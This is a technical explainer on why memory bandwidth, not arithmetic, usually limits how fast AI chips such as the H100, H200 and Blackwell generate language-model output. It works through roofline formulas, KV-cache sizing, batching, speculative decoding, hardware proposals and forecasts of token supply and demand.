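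AMD's competing MI455X has 432 gigabytes of memory and 23.3 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to Hardwareluxx, so Rubin is not the limit of what designers can currently build. Buyers can also get more memory by buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped has been growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. But the links between chips have improved more slowly than the memory since 2020.

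## Where the time goes when a language model answers

A widening gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth slows a program only if the program does few operations on each byte it loads. A language model does many operations per byte while it processes a question, so arithmetic speed usually limits this stage. Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast the model generates the answer, because it then does very few operations per byte.

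### Prefill and decode

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in a long series of large tables. For each token, the chip uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token.

The tables are far too large for the chip's SRAM, so the chip loads them from HBM on every pass. A pass is one trip through all the tables, and it can handle many tokens.

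During prefill, the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can handle them in the same pass. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens, the chip loads each parameter once and uses it 1,000 times.

During decode, the model writes its answer one token per pass, because each new token depends on the tokens before it. For every token, the chip has to load all 70 billion parameters again, and it uses each of them once.

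The model also has to use the earlier text, in a step called attention. It compares the new token with sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it calculated from each earlier token. The chip stores these numbers in HBM as the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, the work of writing n tokens would then grow with n² in most of the model and with n³ in attention. With the cache, it grows with n in most of the model and with n² in attention, but the chip has to read the cache as well as the parameters in every decode pass.

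### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, published in 2008 the formula that also gives the H100's threshold of about 300 operations per byte:

speed = min(P, B × I)

P is the peak arithmetic speed, B is the memory bandwidth and I is the number of operations per byte. The speed, plotted against I on logarithmic scales, rises along a slope until it reaches P and then stays flat, like the outline of a roof. The corner, at the threshold I = P/B, is called the ridge point.

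Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors that fitted the same socket and so had the same memory bandwidth. The newer one had twice as many cores, each twice as fast, which raised the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. The four scientific programs they tested did between 0.17 and 1.64 operations per byte, so none could run at the newer chip's full speed. Williams and colleagues already expected that memory bandwidth would often be the limit for the foreseeable future.

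A language model does 2b operations on each parameter in a pass over b tokens. If a parameter takes up p bytes, the pass does 2b/p operations per byte of parameters. Loading and arithmetic take equally long when this equals P/B, which gives

b* = pP / 2B

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) shows that b* is also the best number of requests to serve together when texts are short. Serving fewer raises the cost per token without making answers faster, while serving more slows every answer without lowering the cost per token.

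For the H100, P is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that because it includes operations the chip skips when a value is zero. Nvidia has sold several versions of the H100 with different memory.

| Version | Memory capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | 8-bit operations per second (10¹²) | b* (tokens per pass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, standard version | 80 | 3.35 | 1,979 | 295 |
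| H100 PCIe card | 80 | 2.0 | 1,513 | 378 |
| H100 NVL | 94 | 3.9 | 1,670 | 214 |
| H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 1,979 | 206 |

Parameters of 16 bits give the same b*, because they are twice as large and the chip does half as many operations per second on them. How To Scale Your Model gives a threshold of 240 for the TPU v5e, one of Google's AI chips.

### A 70-billion-parameter model on one H100

In 8-bit form, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 GB and fits into the H100's 80 GB of memory. Each token requires reading the whole model once, which takes 20.9 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second, so a single user gets at most about 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic units can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second, and each token takes 140 billion, so they could produce about 14,000 tokens per second. The ratio between the two rates is 295, and the blog post *How fast can an LLM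 go?* (2026) arrives at the same threshold.

For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the arithmetic in prefill takes 0.57 seconds and loading the parameters takes 0.02. Writing a 500-token answer, the decode phase, then takes at least 10.8 seconds if the chip serves no other users. Prefill does 94% of the operations in 5% of the time. Reasoning models spend an even larger share of their time in decode because they write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

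To use the arithmetic units fully during decode, the chip would have to write 295 answers at once. Operators do group requests into batches for this reason, but every request needs a KV cache of its own. The cache takes up

2 × layers × heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values, and the heads are parallel copies of the attention step that store them. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8 such heads of 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, its cache takes up about 328 kilobytes per token, so a request with 8,192 tokens needs 2.7 GB. The model leaves 10 GB of the H100's memory free, enough for three such requests.

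The cache also takes time to read. How To Scale Your Model gives the time for one decode pass as

t = bK/B + max(2bN/P, pN/B)

Here b is the number of requests, K is the size of one request's cache in bytes, and N is the number of parameters. The table applies the formula to requests of 8,192 tokens each. The last two rows need far more memory than the chip has, so they show what the chip could do if memory capacity were not a limit.

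| Requests per pass | Memory needed (GB) | Time per pass (ms) | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of arithmetic used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 21.7 | 46 | 46 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 78 | 23.3 | 43 | 129 | 0.9% |
| 32 | 156 | 46.5 | 21 | 688 | 4.9% |
| 295 | 862 | 257 | 3.9 | 1,147 | 8.1% |

With the three requests that fit in memory, the H100 uses about 1% of its arithmetic speed. Even with unlimited memory capacity, it would use only 8%. Requests in a batch share one read of the parameters, but each adds another 2.7 GB of cache to read in every pass. During decode, attention does about one operation per byte of cache, however many requests are in the batch.

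With shorter texts, the chip gets much closer to its arithmetic limit. A request with 500 tokens needs only 0.16 GB, so 61 would fit, and by the same formula the chip would write about 2,550 tokens per second, or 18% of the limit. Measured results are similar. In the August 2024 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, Nvidia reported 11,264 tokens per second on Llama 2 70B for a Blackwell chip, 3.7 times the per-chip figure for a server of eight H100s. That implies about 3,000 tokens per second for each H100, or 21% of the arithmetic limit, not counting the work of reading the prompts. The 1% figure therefore applies to long texts on a single chip, not to language models in general.

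### What the chips do in practice

Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, measured an H100 NVL running four open models. In the matrix multiplications of prefill, the chip ran at 92% of its peak rate. In decode with up to eight requests, it ran at only 7.9%, while memory traffic was at about 64% of its peak. Waiting for data accounted for 70% to 84% of the delays in decode, compared with 19% to 36% in prefill.

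Even the 7.9% figure overstates the useful work, because the chip's activity counter includes padding. The H100 multiplies 16-bit numbers in blocks of 64 rows. In decode, each request fills only one row, and the chip pads the rest with zeros. For one step of Llama 3 8B with a single request, Siavashi and colleagues calculate that the useful work was about 0.11% of the chip's peak.

When the batch size increased from one request to 32, the activity reading for the matrix multiplications of Qwen3-14B rose from 12% to 72%, although half of each block was still padding. The time per token fell from 10.1 to 2.4 milliseconds, so a batch 32 times as large produced only 4.2 times as many tokens per second. Attention took up half of the running time.

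Engineers had often read such diminishing returns as a sign that arithmetic had become the limit. In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) tested this on an H100 with models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, which are small enough to serve hundreds of requests at once. For a model with 2.7 billion parameters, going from 1 to 256 simultaneous requests raised output 34-fold, from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second. They found that during attention the chip spent more than half of its clock cycles waiting for data. With prompts of 161 tokens and answers of 338, prefill took less than 5% of the running time.

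Siavashi and colleagues found that a newer attention program waited mainly for its own parts to synchronise, and less for memory. Better software can therefore change what the chip waits for, even where the roofline model gives the same limit.

Decode also often uses only part of the available bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that an H100 serving one request on a model with 7 billion parameters needed 14.8 milliseconds per token, although loading the data at full bandwidth would take only 4.0 milliseconds. Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, measured 32% of peak bandwidth when four H100s ran Llama 70B for 32 requests. At 32% of peak bandwidth, the 48 passes per second in the example would fall to 15.

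Adiletta and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the time it takes to start each small program on the chip. The H100 also reaches full bandwidth only when it reads about a gigabyte at a time, far more than a typical table in a language model. Faster memory would shorten the loading but not these delays, so the time per token would fall by less than the bandwidth rose. Adiletta and colleagues propose their own chip as the solution, which gives them a reason to stress the H100's weaknesses, but their bandwidth figure is close to the 27% in the single-request test.

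The effect of clock speed is further evidence that decode waits for memory. According to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026), lowering an H200's clock speed slows the matrix multiplications in prefill, but those in decode wait for memory at any clock speed. An operator can therefore save energy by lowering the clock speed during decode, and the model will generate text almost as fast.

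### Spreading the model over many chips

Eight H100s have 80 GB left in total for caches when each holds its own copy of the 70 GB model. Sharing one copy, with an eighth on each chip, leaves 570 GB, enough for 212 requests of 8,192 tokens. In the ideal case, a pass then takes 23.8 milliseconds and the eight chips generate about 8,900 tokens per second, compared with about 1,030 when they work separately. The share of the chips' arithmetic capacity in use rises from 1% to 8%, and each user still gets 42 tokens per second.

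Sharing removes most of the capacity problem but not the bandwidth problem. Once the memory is full, every decode pass must read all of it, and the H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its 80 GB. More chips add capacity and bandwidth in the same proportion, so they serve more requests but don't use their arithmetic units any more fully. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study by Nvidia's research division, treats synchronisation between chips as a fundamental limit alongside bandwidth and capacity.

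An operator can also use the additional chips to write each answer faster instead of serving more people. Each chip then loads a smaller part of the model, but the chips have to exchange intermediate results in every layer. Erdil's estimate of the time per token for a model running on n chips is

t = pN/(nB) + 4 × layers × 2 µs × (√n − 1)

The first term is the time to load the parameters. The second is the time for exchanges between chips, assuming four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per hop between neighbouring chips. Each exchange takes longer as the number of chips grows. The formula leaves out the KV cache, so it applies to short texts. For the 70-billion-parameter model it gives the following figures.

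| H100s sharing the model | Loading (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 0 | 48 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 264 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 310 |
| 64 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 208 |

Beyond about 16 chips, adding more slows the answer. The maximum speed grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth raises it by about a quarter. With this many chips, the delay on the links between them matters more than memory.

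Erdil calls the model crude, but its predictions are roughly right. In 2024 the fastest commercial service for Llama 3 70B that did not use special SRAM chips generated about 150 tokens per second, within a factor of two of the maximum Erdil calculated.

Ma and Patterson point out that engineers built AI supercomputer networks for training, which sends large amounts of data and so needs high bandwidth. But decode sends many small messages, so low latency matters more than high bandwidth.

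### The H200 as a near-experiment

Comparing Nvidia's H200 with its H100 comes close to a controlled test of the claim that memory limits language models. The two chips have the same arithmetic speed and 700-watt power rating, but the H200 has more and faster memory. If arithmetic alone determined speed, they would run a model equally fast.

Nvidia's product page advertises that the H200 has 1.9 times the throughput of the H100 on Llama 2 70B and 1.6 times on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. The Llama test used one chip, prompts of about 2,000 tokens and answers of 128 tokens. The H100 served 8 requests at a time and the H200 served 32, so the comparison includes the effect of larger batches.

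The formulas above can separate the effects of bandwidth and capacity. For this test, they predict that the H200 would be 2.3 times as fast as the H100, assuming 8-bit parameters and ideal hardware. With the batch kept at 8, the extra bandwidth alone would make it 1.3 times as fast. Most of the predicted gain therefore comes from the extra capacity, which lets four times as many requests share each loading of the parameters. Reading prompts would take up 29% of the H100's time and 65% of the H200's, so arithmetic would become the main limit on the H200.

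MLPerf is a stricter test, because the H100s could share a model across chips to make up for their smaller memory. In the March 2024 results, Nvidia reported that the H200 was up to 28% faster than the H100 on Llama 2 70B at the same power. Nvidia attributed the gain to greater bandwidth and to less communication, since the model no longer had to be split between chips. It described the H200's run as limited by arithmetic. Raising the power limit to 1,000 watts added another 11% to 14%, which fits that description because more power helps mainly when the arithmetic units are busy.

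On Mixtral 8x7B, the H200's advantage in the August 2024 round was only 13%. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which stores 46.7 billion parameters but uses 12.9 billion for each token. In 8-bit form it takes up 47 GB, so it fits easily on one H100, which probably explains why the H200's extra capacity helped less.

All these figures come from Nvidia, which sells both chips, although MLPerf sets common rules for its tests. They show that better memory alone can raise throughput by 13% to 90%, depending on the model and the test, and that one improvement in memory can move the bottleneck back to arithmetic, at least for fairly short texts.

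### The energy cost of fetching data

Adiletta and colleagues put the energy for reading HBM3E, the memory in the H200 and Blackwell, at 3.44 picojoules per bit. Loading one 8-bit parameter therefore takes about 28 picojoules. The two operations performed on it take about 2 picojoules at most, based on their measurement of roughly 1 picojoule per 16-bit operation when an H100 is fully busy.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, one pass uses 1.9 joules to load the parameters, compared with 0.14 joules for the arithmetic of one token. Batching reduces the difference because one load serves every request in the batch. Loading and arithmetic use equal energy at 14 requests, but they take equal time only at 295. Batches of a few dozen requests avoid most of the wasted energy, even though they leave most of the arithmetic units idle.

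HBM uses much less energy per bit transferred than ordinary memory modules. By Ma and Patterson's round figures, a stack of HBM4 at full bandwidth draws 40 watts, or about 3 picojoules per bit, while a DDR5 module draws 12 watts, or about 29 picojoules per bit. The older estimate that Patel and Singh give for DRAM works out at 20 to 41 picojoules per bit, which is still about right for ordinary modules but roughly ten times too high for HBM.

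Most of the energy HBM uses goes into moving data inside the stack. Adiletta and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that internal wiring uses 74% of the energy, the connection to the processor 14%, and opening rows of cells 12%. Data travels farther in higher-capacity stacks, so they use more energy per bit.

The two phases also differ in power use. When Adiletta and colleagues ran Llama 70B on four H100s with 16,000-token prompts, the chips drew 90% of their rated power in prefill and 34% in decode. A data centre that reserves full power for every chip would leave much of it unused during decode.

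### Work that memory does not limit

Prefill is the clearest exception within language models, but it needs enough new tokens per pass. A prompt much shorter than 295 tokens leaves the H100's arithmetic units idle part of the time unless the operator combines it with others. Long chats can cause the same problem, because the server often keeps the KV cache of the earlier conversation and processes only the latest message. In an extreme case, with more than 99% of the prompt already cached, Siavashi and colleagues measured 23% of peak arithmetic activity, compared with 92% for a new prompt.

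Mixture-of-experts models have a higher threshold because each token uses only some of the parameters. Mixtral uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token, so if the tokens in a pass together use all of them, the threshold on an H100 rises from 295 tokens to about 1,070 (295 × 46.7/12.9). A 500-token prompt would keep the arithmetic units busy in an ordinary model but leave them idle part of the time in Mixtral.

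During prefill, attention does about T/2 operations per byte for a prompt of T tokens, because the model compares every token with many others. How To Scale Your Model therefore estimates that memory bandwidth stops limiting attention on the TPU v5e once the prompt is longer than about 480 tokens. During decode, attention does only about one operation per byte, so changing the chip or batch size does little to help.

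Image diffusion models are another exception. They produce the whole image in one step and then refine it repeatedly. Ma and Patterson list diffusion as the only current trend in AI models that mainly needs more arithmetic.

Training also uses large batches, so the chip reuses each parameter many times after loading it, as in prefill. The training texts already exist, so the model does not have to generate them one token at a time or keep a KV cache between passes. But training a large model takes thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. If the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic and the chip cannot do both at once, faster links between chips will help more than faster memory.

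## How far new chips and software have eased the memory limit

Chip makers have added a lot of memory since the first language models ran short of it. In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 could together read 70 million terabytes per second from their HBM, and that this total had been growing 4.1-fold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold for arithmetic capacity. By these estimates, memory bandwidth has been catching up with arithmetic capacity.

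### Bandwidth in total

Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips shipped in each quarter by the bandwidth of each model. The main difficulty was that Nvidia reports sales of the H100 and H200 together, although the H200 has 1.4 times the bandwidth. Epoch AI assumed that the H200's share rose along a logistic curve and fitted the curve to reported figures, such as about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 and 85% in early 2025. A logistic curve is much safer here than in a forecast, because the data cover the whole rise and a share cannot exceed 100%. The resulting bandwidth estimate is 68 to 75 million terabytes per second, growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year.

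The comparison with arithmetic makes memory look better than it should, however, because the 3.3-fold figure is the growth of quarterly sales, while the 4.1-fold figure is the growth of a running total that starts from zero in 2022. Such a total at first grows faster than the sales added to it. If sales grow 3.3-fold a year for four years, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of their running total gives a growth rate of about 4.2-fold a year. This effect could account for the whole difference.

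By late 2025 buyers had about 20 million H100-equivalents of arithmetic, so the 70 million terabytes per second of memory bandwidth works out to 3.5 per H100-equivalent. An H100 has 3.35, and for the same amount of arithmetic an A100 has 6.4 and a Rubin chip has 2.2. Bandwidth has therefore roughly kept pace with arithmetic since the H100, mostly because customers bought many chips with more memory, such as the H200. This is evidence that the gap is not steadily widening in the chips companies own, but not that it has closed.

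Epoch AI treats the total as a rough proxy for how many requests the world's chips can serve. The total does not show whether the chips' arithmetic units are busy.

### A test built for agents

Epoch AI introduced a better measure, the Inference Performance Index, in November 2026 (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index compares chips by memory and links between chips as well as arithmetic. It simulates AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a long task by calling tools and reading the results. Each simulated request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the KV cache and about 1,000 new ones to process, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. The index estimates how many such requests a chip can serve at the same time.

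Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity for running agents across all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while peak 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the Ultra version, provided 73% of the capacity for agents but 50% of the arithmetic capacity.

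A GB300, the form in which Nvidia sells Blackwell Ultra in large racks, counts as eight H200s on the index. None of the memory specifications rose nearly eightfold from the H200 to the GB300. The VR200, the Rubin version, is expected to score about 2.2 times as high as the GB300.

| Measure | GB300 relative to H200 | Rubin relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Fastest arithmetic at 8 bits or fewer | 7.6 | 2.3 |
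| Memory bandwidth | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Memory capacity | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Inference Performance Index | 8 | 2.2 |

Much of the first jump probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the GB300's matrix units support and the H200's do not. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists only 8-bit units for the H200. For Rubin, 4-bit speed and bandwidth both rise about as much as the index, so it is unclear from the figures which of them is the limit.

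Linking more chips together also leaves more memory per chip for contexts, because the chips can share one copy of the model. Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 GB at 4 bits each. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), its cache for 8,000 tokens takes up 280 MB, so a context of 262,000 tokens needs about 9.2 GB. A server of eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory, which leaves room for 68 of these contexts after storing the model, or 8.5 per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 TB, which leaves room for nearly 2,200, or about 30 per chip. Of this increase per chip, a factor of two comes from each chip having twice as much memory, and a further factor of 1.8 comes from sharing one copy of the model among 72 chips instead of eight.

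Sharing works only if the links between the chips are fast, which is why Nvidia sells these chips as a rack. Nvidia's figure for the improvement is much higher than Epoch AI's. On a benchmark of recorded coding tasks, Nvidia reports that the GB300 serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. A GB300 draws twice as much power as an H200, so the gain per chip would be even greater. But the 20-fold figure is a best case for one model at a strict response speed, and it comes from the company that sells the chips.

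Epoch AI's index estimates what the hardware could do and doesn't account for how mature the software is. In a check with another model, Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half of its predicted throughput. An equal shortfall on every chip would leave the growth rate unchanged, but the gain would be smaller if older chips with well-tuned software came closer to their potential. For example, if the H200 reached 80% of its predicted throughput and the GB300 reached 50%, the GB300's eightfold advantage would shrink to fivefold.

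The pace will also be hard to repeat. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, while the total grew 4.6-fold. The total's growth should therefore slow towards that of the additions, as with the sales of AI chips. Nvidia's introduction of 4-bit arithmetic was a one-time gain, and the next step on the index is about a quarter the size of the last.

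### Fewer bits per number

Storing a model's parameters in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the memory they take up and the time it takes to load them. Throughput can much more than double, because the freed memory can hold the caches of other requests. The table shows results from the same idealized formula for the earlier model with 70 billion parameters on one H100, with requests of 8,192 tokens.

| Bits per parameter | Bits per cached number | Requests that fit | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
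|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 3 | 43 | 129 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 43 | 688 |
| 4 | 8 | 33 | 42 | 1,394 |

Total output rises elevenfold, but each user waits as long as before because the chip still reads its full memory in every pass. An operator who wanted faster answers could serve fewer requests, but would give up most of the gain in total output.

Storing parameters as 4-bit numbers makes a model less accurate. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the parameters are rounded heavily, and developers have to choose scales for small groups of parameters to keep the errors low. There is also little memory left to save by lowering precision further, since even one bit per parameter would save only another factor of four.

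### Models that use a few of their parameters at a time

Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Not counting attention, this cuts arithmetic about 31-fold, from 2 trillion operations per token to about 64 billion. All trillion parameters still have to be in memory, because the next token may need any of them. Ma and Patterson list mixture-of-experts models among the trends that make memory and communication more of a problem in the decode phase, their main concern.

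The effect on bandwidth depends on the number of users. With one user, the chips load only the 16 GB that the current token uses. Each additional user needs a partly different 16 GB. Epoch AI estimates that above roughly 100 users, the chips load nearly all 500 GB in every pass, so the design still saves arithmetic but almost no bandwidth.

Like Mixtral, Kimi K2.6 also needs many more tokens per pass than an ordinary model to keep the arithmetic units busy. On a GB300 with 4-bit arithmetic, an ordinary model needs about 470 tokens and Kimi K2.6 about 14,600. Mixture-of-experts models address a shortage of arithmetic, yet they became standard for large models while arithmetic was cheaper than memory. Developers adopted them because they want the quality of a trillion parameters without paying for the arithmetic that an ordinary model of that size would need in training.

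### Smaller caches

Kimi K2.6's cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 for Llama 3 70B. About half of the difference comes from storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. Most of the rest comes from multi-head latent attention, which compresses the cache by storing one short list of numbers per layer for each token. The model can reconstruct the keys and values of all its attention heads from that list.

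Reconstructing the keys and values for every new token would waste a lot of arithmetic. The model instead combines the reconstruction step with its other calculations in advance and compares tokens directly in compressed form. Each compressed list has 512 numbers, compared with 128 in a single head's key, so attention takes three to four times as much arithmetic. The arithmetic units are mostly idle during decode, so the extra work adds little time until those units become the limit on speed.

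Operators can also move a cache out of HBM when nobody is using it. An agent often waits for a tool or a person, and its cache occupies expensive memory in the meantime. *Google擴展第8代TPU陣容 迎AI代理算力爆發期*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that in November 2026 Google presented software that pauses idle agents within milliseconds and moves their working memory off the chip. Using Ma and Patterson's round figures for memory speeds, bringing back a 9.2 GB cache would take about 0.2 seconds from one ordinary DRAM module and 2.3 seconds from a flash card. Using several modules or cards in parallel would shorten the wait.

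Google announced a new chip module, the TPU 8i Max, at the same time. It joins two existing chips, so it has twice the arithmetic capacity, SRAM and HBM bandwidth of one. The number of bytes per operation stays the same, although the outlet presents the module as a way through the "memory wall". The benefit is that each processor can reach more memory quickly.

### Guessing several tokens at once

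Speculative decoding reduces how often a chip must load the large model's parameters and, unlike batching, how often it must read the caches. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. The large model keeps the guesses before the first wrong one and replaces that one with its own choice.

If the draft model proposes k tokens and each is right with probability a, the average number of tokens gained per pass is

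(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With four proposals and a = 0.8, a pass yields 3.4 tokens. The large model does the arithmetic for five, so it does about 1.5 times the normal arithmetic per useful token. At a = 0.5, a pass yields only 1.9 tokens, and this rises to 2.6 times.

Epoch AI estimates that current methods speed up decode about threefold and whole requests 1.6- to 2-fold, since prefill does not benefit. The speedup matters a good deal for racks with full memories. Reading all 20.7 terabytes of a GB300 rack once takes 36 milliseconds even at full bandwidth, so at one token per pass a user would receive at most 28 tokens per second. Epoch AI regards 35 as about the slowest acceptable speed. Generating three tokens per pass raises the limit to about 83.

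Speculative decoding stops helping when arithmetic becomes the limit, because checking wrong guesses then takes time away from other requests.

### Separating prefill from decode

Prefill mostly needs arithmetic and decode mostly needs memory bandwidth, so a chip that does one after the other always leaves some of its capacity idle. Engineers can get around this by overlapping the phases on the same chips or by running each phase on separate chips.

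Epoch AI worked out the benefit of overlapping for a rack of 72 GB200s running Kimi K2.6, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. For a batch of B requests, the arithmetic of both phases takes about 1.5B milliseconds. Moving the data takes 869 + 0.5B milliseconds, where 869 is the time to load the model a thousand times and 0.5B is the time to read the caches. If the two can run at the same time, the batch takes

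max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B) milliseconds

Arithmetic time and memory time are equal at 869 requests, when the batch takes 1.3 seconds. Above that number, arithmetic becomes the limit again. Running prefill first and decode afterwards would take about 2.2 seconds, so software that overlaps them can gain a factor of 1.7 without new hardware. In practice they overlap only partly, because attention has to run separately for each request.

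With separate chips, a designer can leave expensive memory off the prefill chip, as Nvidia planned for Rubin CPX. Ma and Patterson note that the two phases already often run on different servers. The drawback is that the cache has to be moved from one to the other, which for Kimi K2.6 means transferring 280 MB for a prompt of 8,000 tokens. The operator also has to guess the right mix of chips, and if customers' requests change, one group will be underused.

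Agents make it harder to run prefill on a separate chip. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, based on recorded sessions of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, gives an illustrative request in which the model reads 234,900 tokens from its cache, processes 1,600 new ones and writes 390. Processing even those 1,600 tokens requires the whole cache, so the prefill chip would have to keep a copy of it, about 8 GB, or fetch it for every request.

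### Chips filled with SRAM

Keeping a whole model in SRAM, as Cerebras and Groq tried to do, is difficult because SRAM takes up so much area. With TSMC's cell of 0.021 square micrometres, the cells alone take up 168 square millimetres per gigabyte. A chip the size of the H100 containing only SRAM cells would hold about 4.8 GB. Kimi K2.6 would need more than 100 such chips for its parameters, and a single cached context of 262,000 tokens would fill two more.

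Cerebras makes one giant chip from an entire silicon wafer, which avoids most of the slow links between separate chips. Groq connected many ordinary-sized chips. Both companies eventually had to add DRAM, but the idea is still in use. Nvidia has included a Groq design in its Rubin platform, alongside chips with HBM.

Combining SRAM and HBM makes sense because parameters and caches are used differently. All requests use the same parameters, so a gigabyte of SRAM that stores them serves every user at once. Each cache serves one user and grows with the conversation, so HBM suits it better. The combination can generate answers very quickly, but the operator needs many SRAM chips before the first user benefits, and it is worthwhile only for customers who pay extra for speed.

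### Four proposals for new hardware

Ma and Patterson, both at Google, argue that no mainstream AI chip has yet been designed only for running language models, and they propose four directions for research. Their motive is partly cost. The price of HBM per gigabyte rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, and DRAM chips now take more than ten years to quadruple in capacity, which used to take three to six.

High-bandwidth flash would stack flash memory chips the way HBM stacks DRAM. The table compares one such stack with HBM4, using Ma and Patterson's round figures.

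| Property | HBM4 stack | High-bandwidth flash stack |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (GB) | 48 | 512 |
| Read bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,638 | 1,638 |
| Power (watts) | 40 | under 80 |
| Time to respond (nanoseconds) | 10 to 100 | thousands |
| Smallest read (bytes) | 32 | 4,096 |
| Lifetime number of writes | high | low |

One flash stack could store all of Kimi K2.6. Reading all the parameters would take 0.3 seconds, far too long to do for each token, but reading the 16 GB needed for one user's token would take about 10 milliseconds. Flash therefore suits mixture-of-experts models that use a small share of their parameters for each token. It does not suit KV caches, because every new token adds data and flash wears out with repeated writes. Ma and Patterson suggest also using it for text that changes slowly, such as a store of web pages or a company's code.

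Processing near memory brings arithmetic units closer to the data. An older approach puts them on the DRAM chip itself, which gives five to ten times the bandwidth per watt. But each unit can then reach only 32 to 64 MB, so Kimi K2.6 would have to be split into 8,000 to 16,000 pieces that rarely need to exchange results. Circuits made with a DRAM process are also slow. Ma and Patterson prefer to keep the arithmetic units and memory on separate chips placed very close together. This gives a smaller gain of two to five times, but each piece can be 16 to 32 GB.

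Stacking memory on the processor is a special case of this. The connections run vertically across the whole surface of the chip, so the length of its edge no longer limits bandwidth. A simpler version puts arithmetic units into the base of an ordinary HBM stack. This leaves bandwidth unchanged, but Ma and Patterson estimate that it cuts power two- to threefold. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate that the link to the processor accounts for only 14% of HBM's energy, unless the saving also includes the energy for moving data within the processor.

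A processor with memory on top is harder to cool. Designers could lower its clock speed and voltage, since decode needs little arithmetic. For the last sixty years, designers have instead sought as much arithmetic as the heat allowed.

The remaining proposal is to reduce delays in the network between chips. Ma and Patterson suggest layouts in which a message passes through fewer chips, and network switches that add up partial results along the way. They also suggest that a chip could use an old result if a message arrives too late, provided the answer remains good enough. The benefit could be large when many chips work together on one answer. By Erdil's formula, halving the delay per hop would raise the maximum speed of the 70-billion-parameter model from about 310 to 470 tokens per second.

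These are research directions, and the numbers behind them are rough. Only low-latency links could reach customers without new kinds of memory chip.

### Supply and demand for tokens

Whether the remedies are enough depends on how fast demand grows. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6 and every user received at least 35 tokens per second. These chips provided about 40% of the world's AI arithmetic capacity at the end of 2025.

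The researchers calculated ideal speeds and then compared them with 111 real test runs of a closely related model. The tests implied that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure is close to the 27% and 32% measured on H100s. After this correction, the researchers estimated that the chips could write 20 billion tokens per second for short prompts but only 500 million for long ones.

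Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by the tokens that Google reports processing and by an estimate for all providers. To estimate the level of demand, Epoch AI assumed that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at large technology companies. Worldwide demand would be about 200 million tokens per second at Meta's average use, and 4 billion at the reported spending limit for some Apple engineers.

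If both trends continue, demand will grow by a factor of 2.9 relative to supply each year. The table shows how long demand would take to catch up with supply, counting from the end of 2025.

| Tokens in prompt | Supply (billion tokens per second) | Years until demand exceeds supply, starting from 4 billion | Years, starting from 0.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 25,000 | 6 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
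| 128,000 | 0.5 | already exceeded | 0.8 |

Including all other AI chips, assuming they are equally efficient, would add about ten months to each figure. The growth rates affect the date more than the levels do, because a tenfold error in demand moves it by only about two years.

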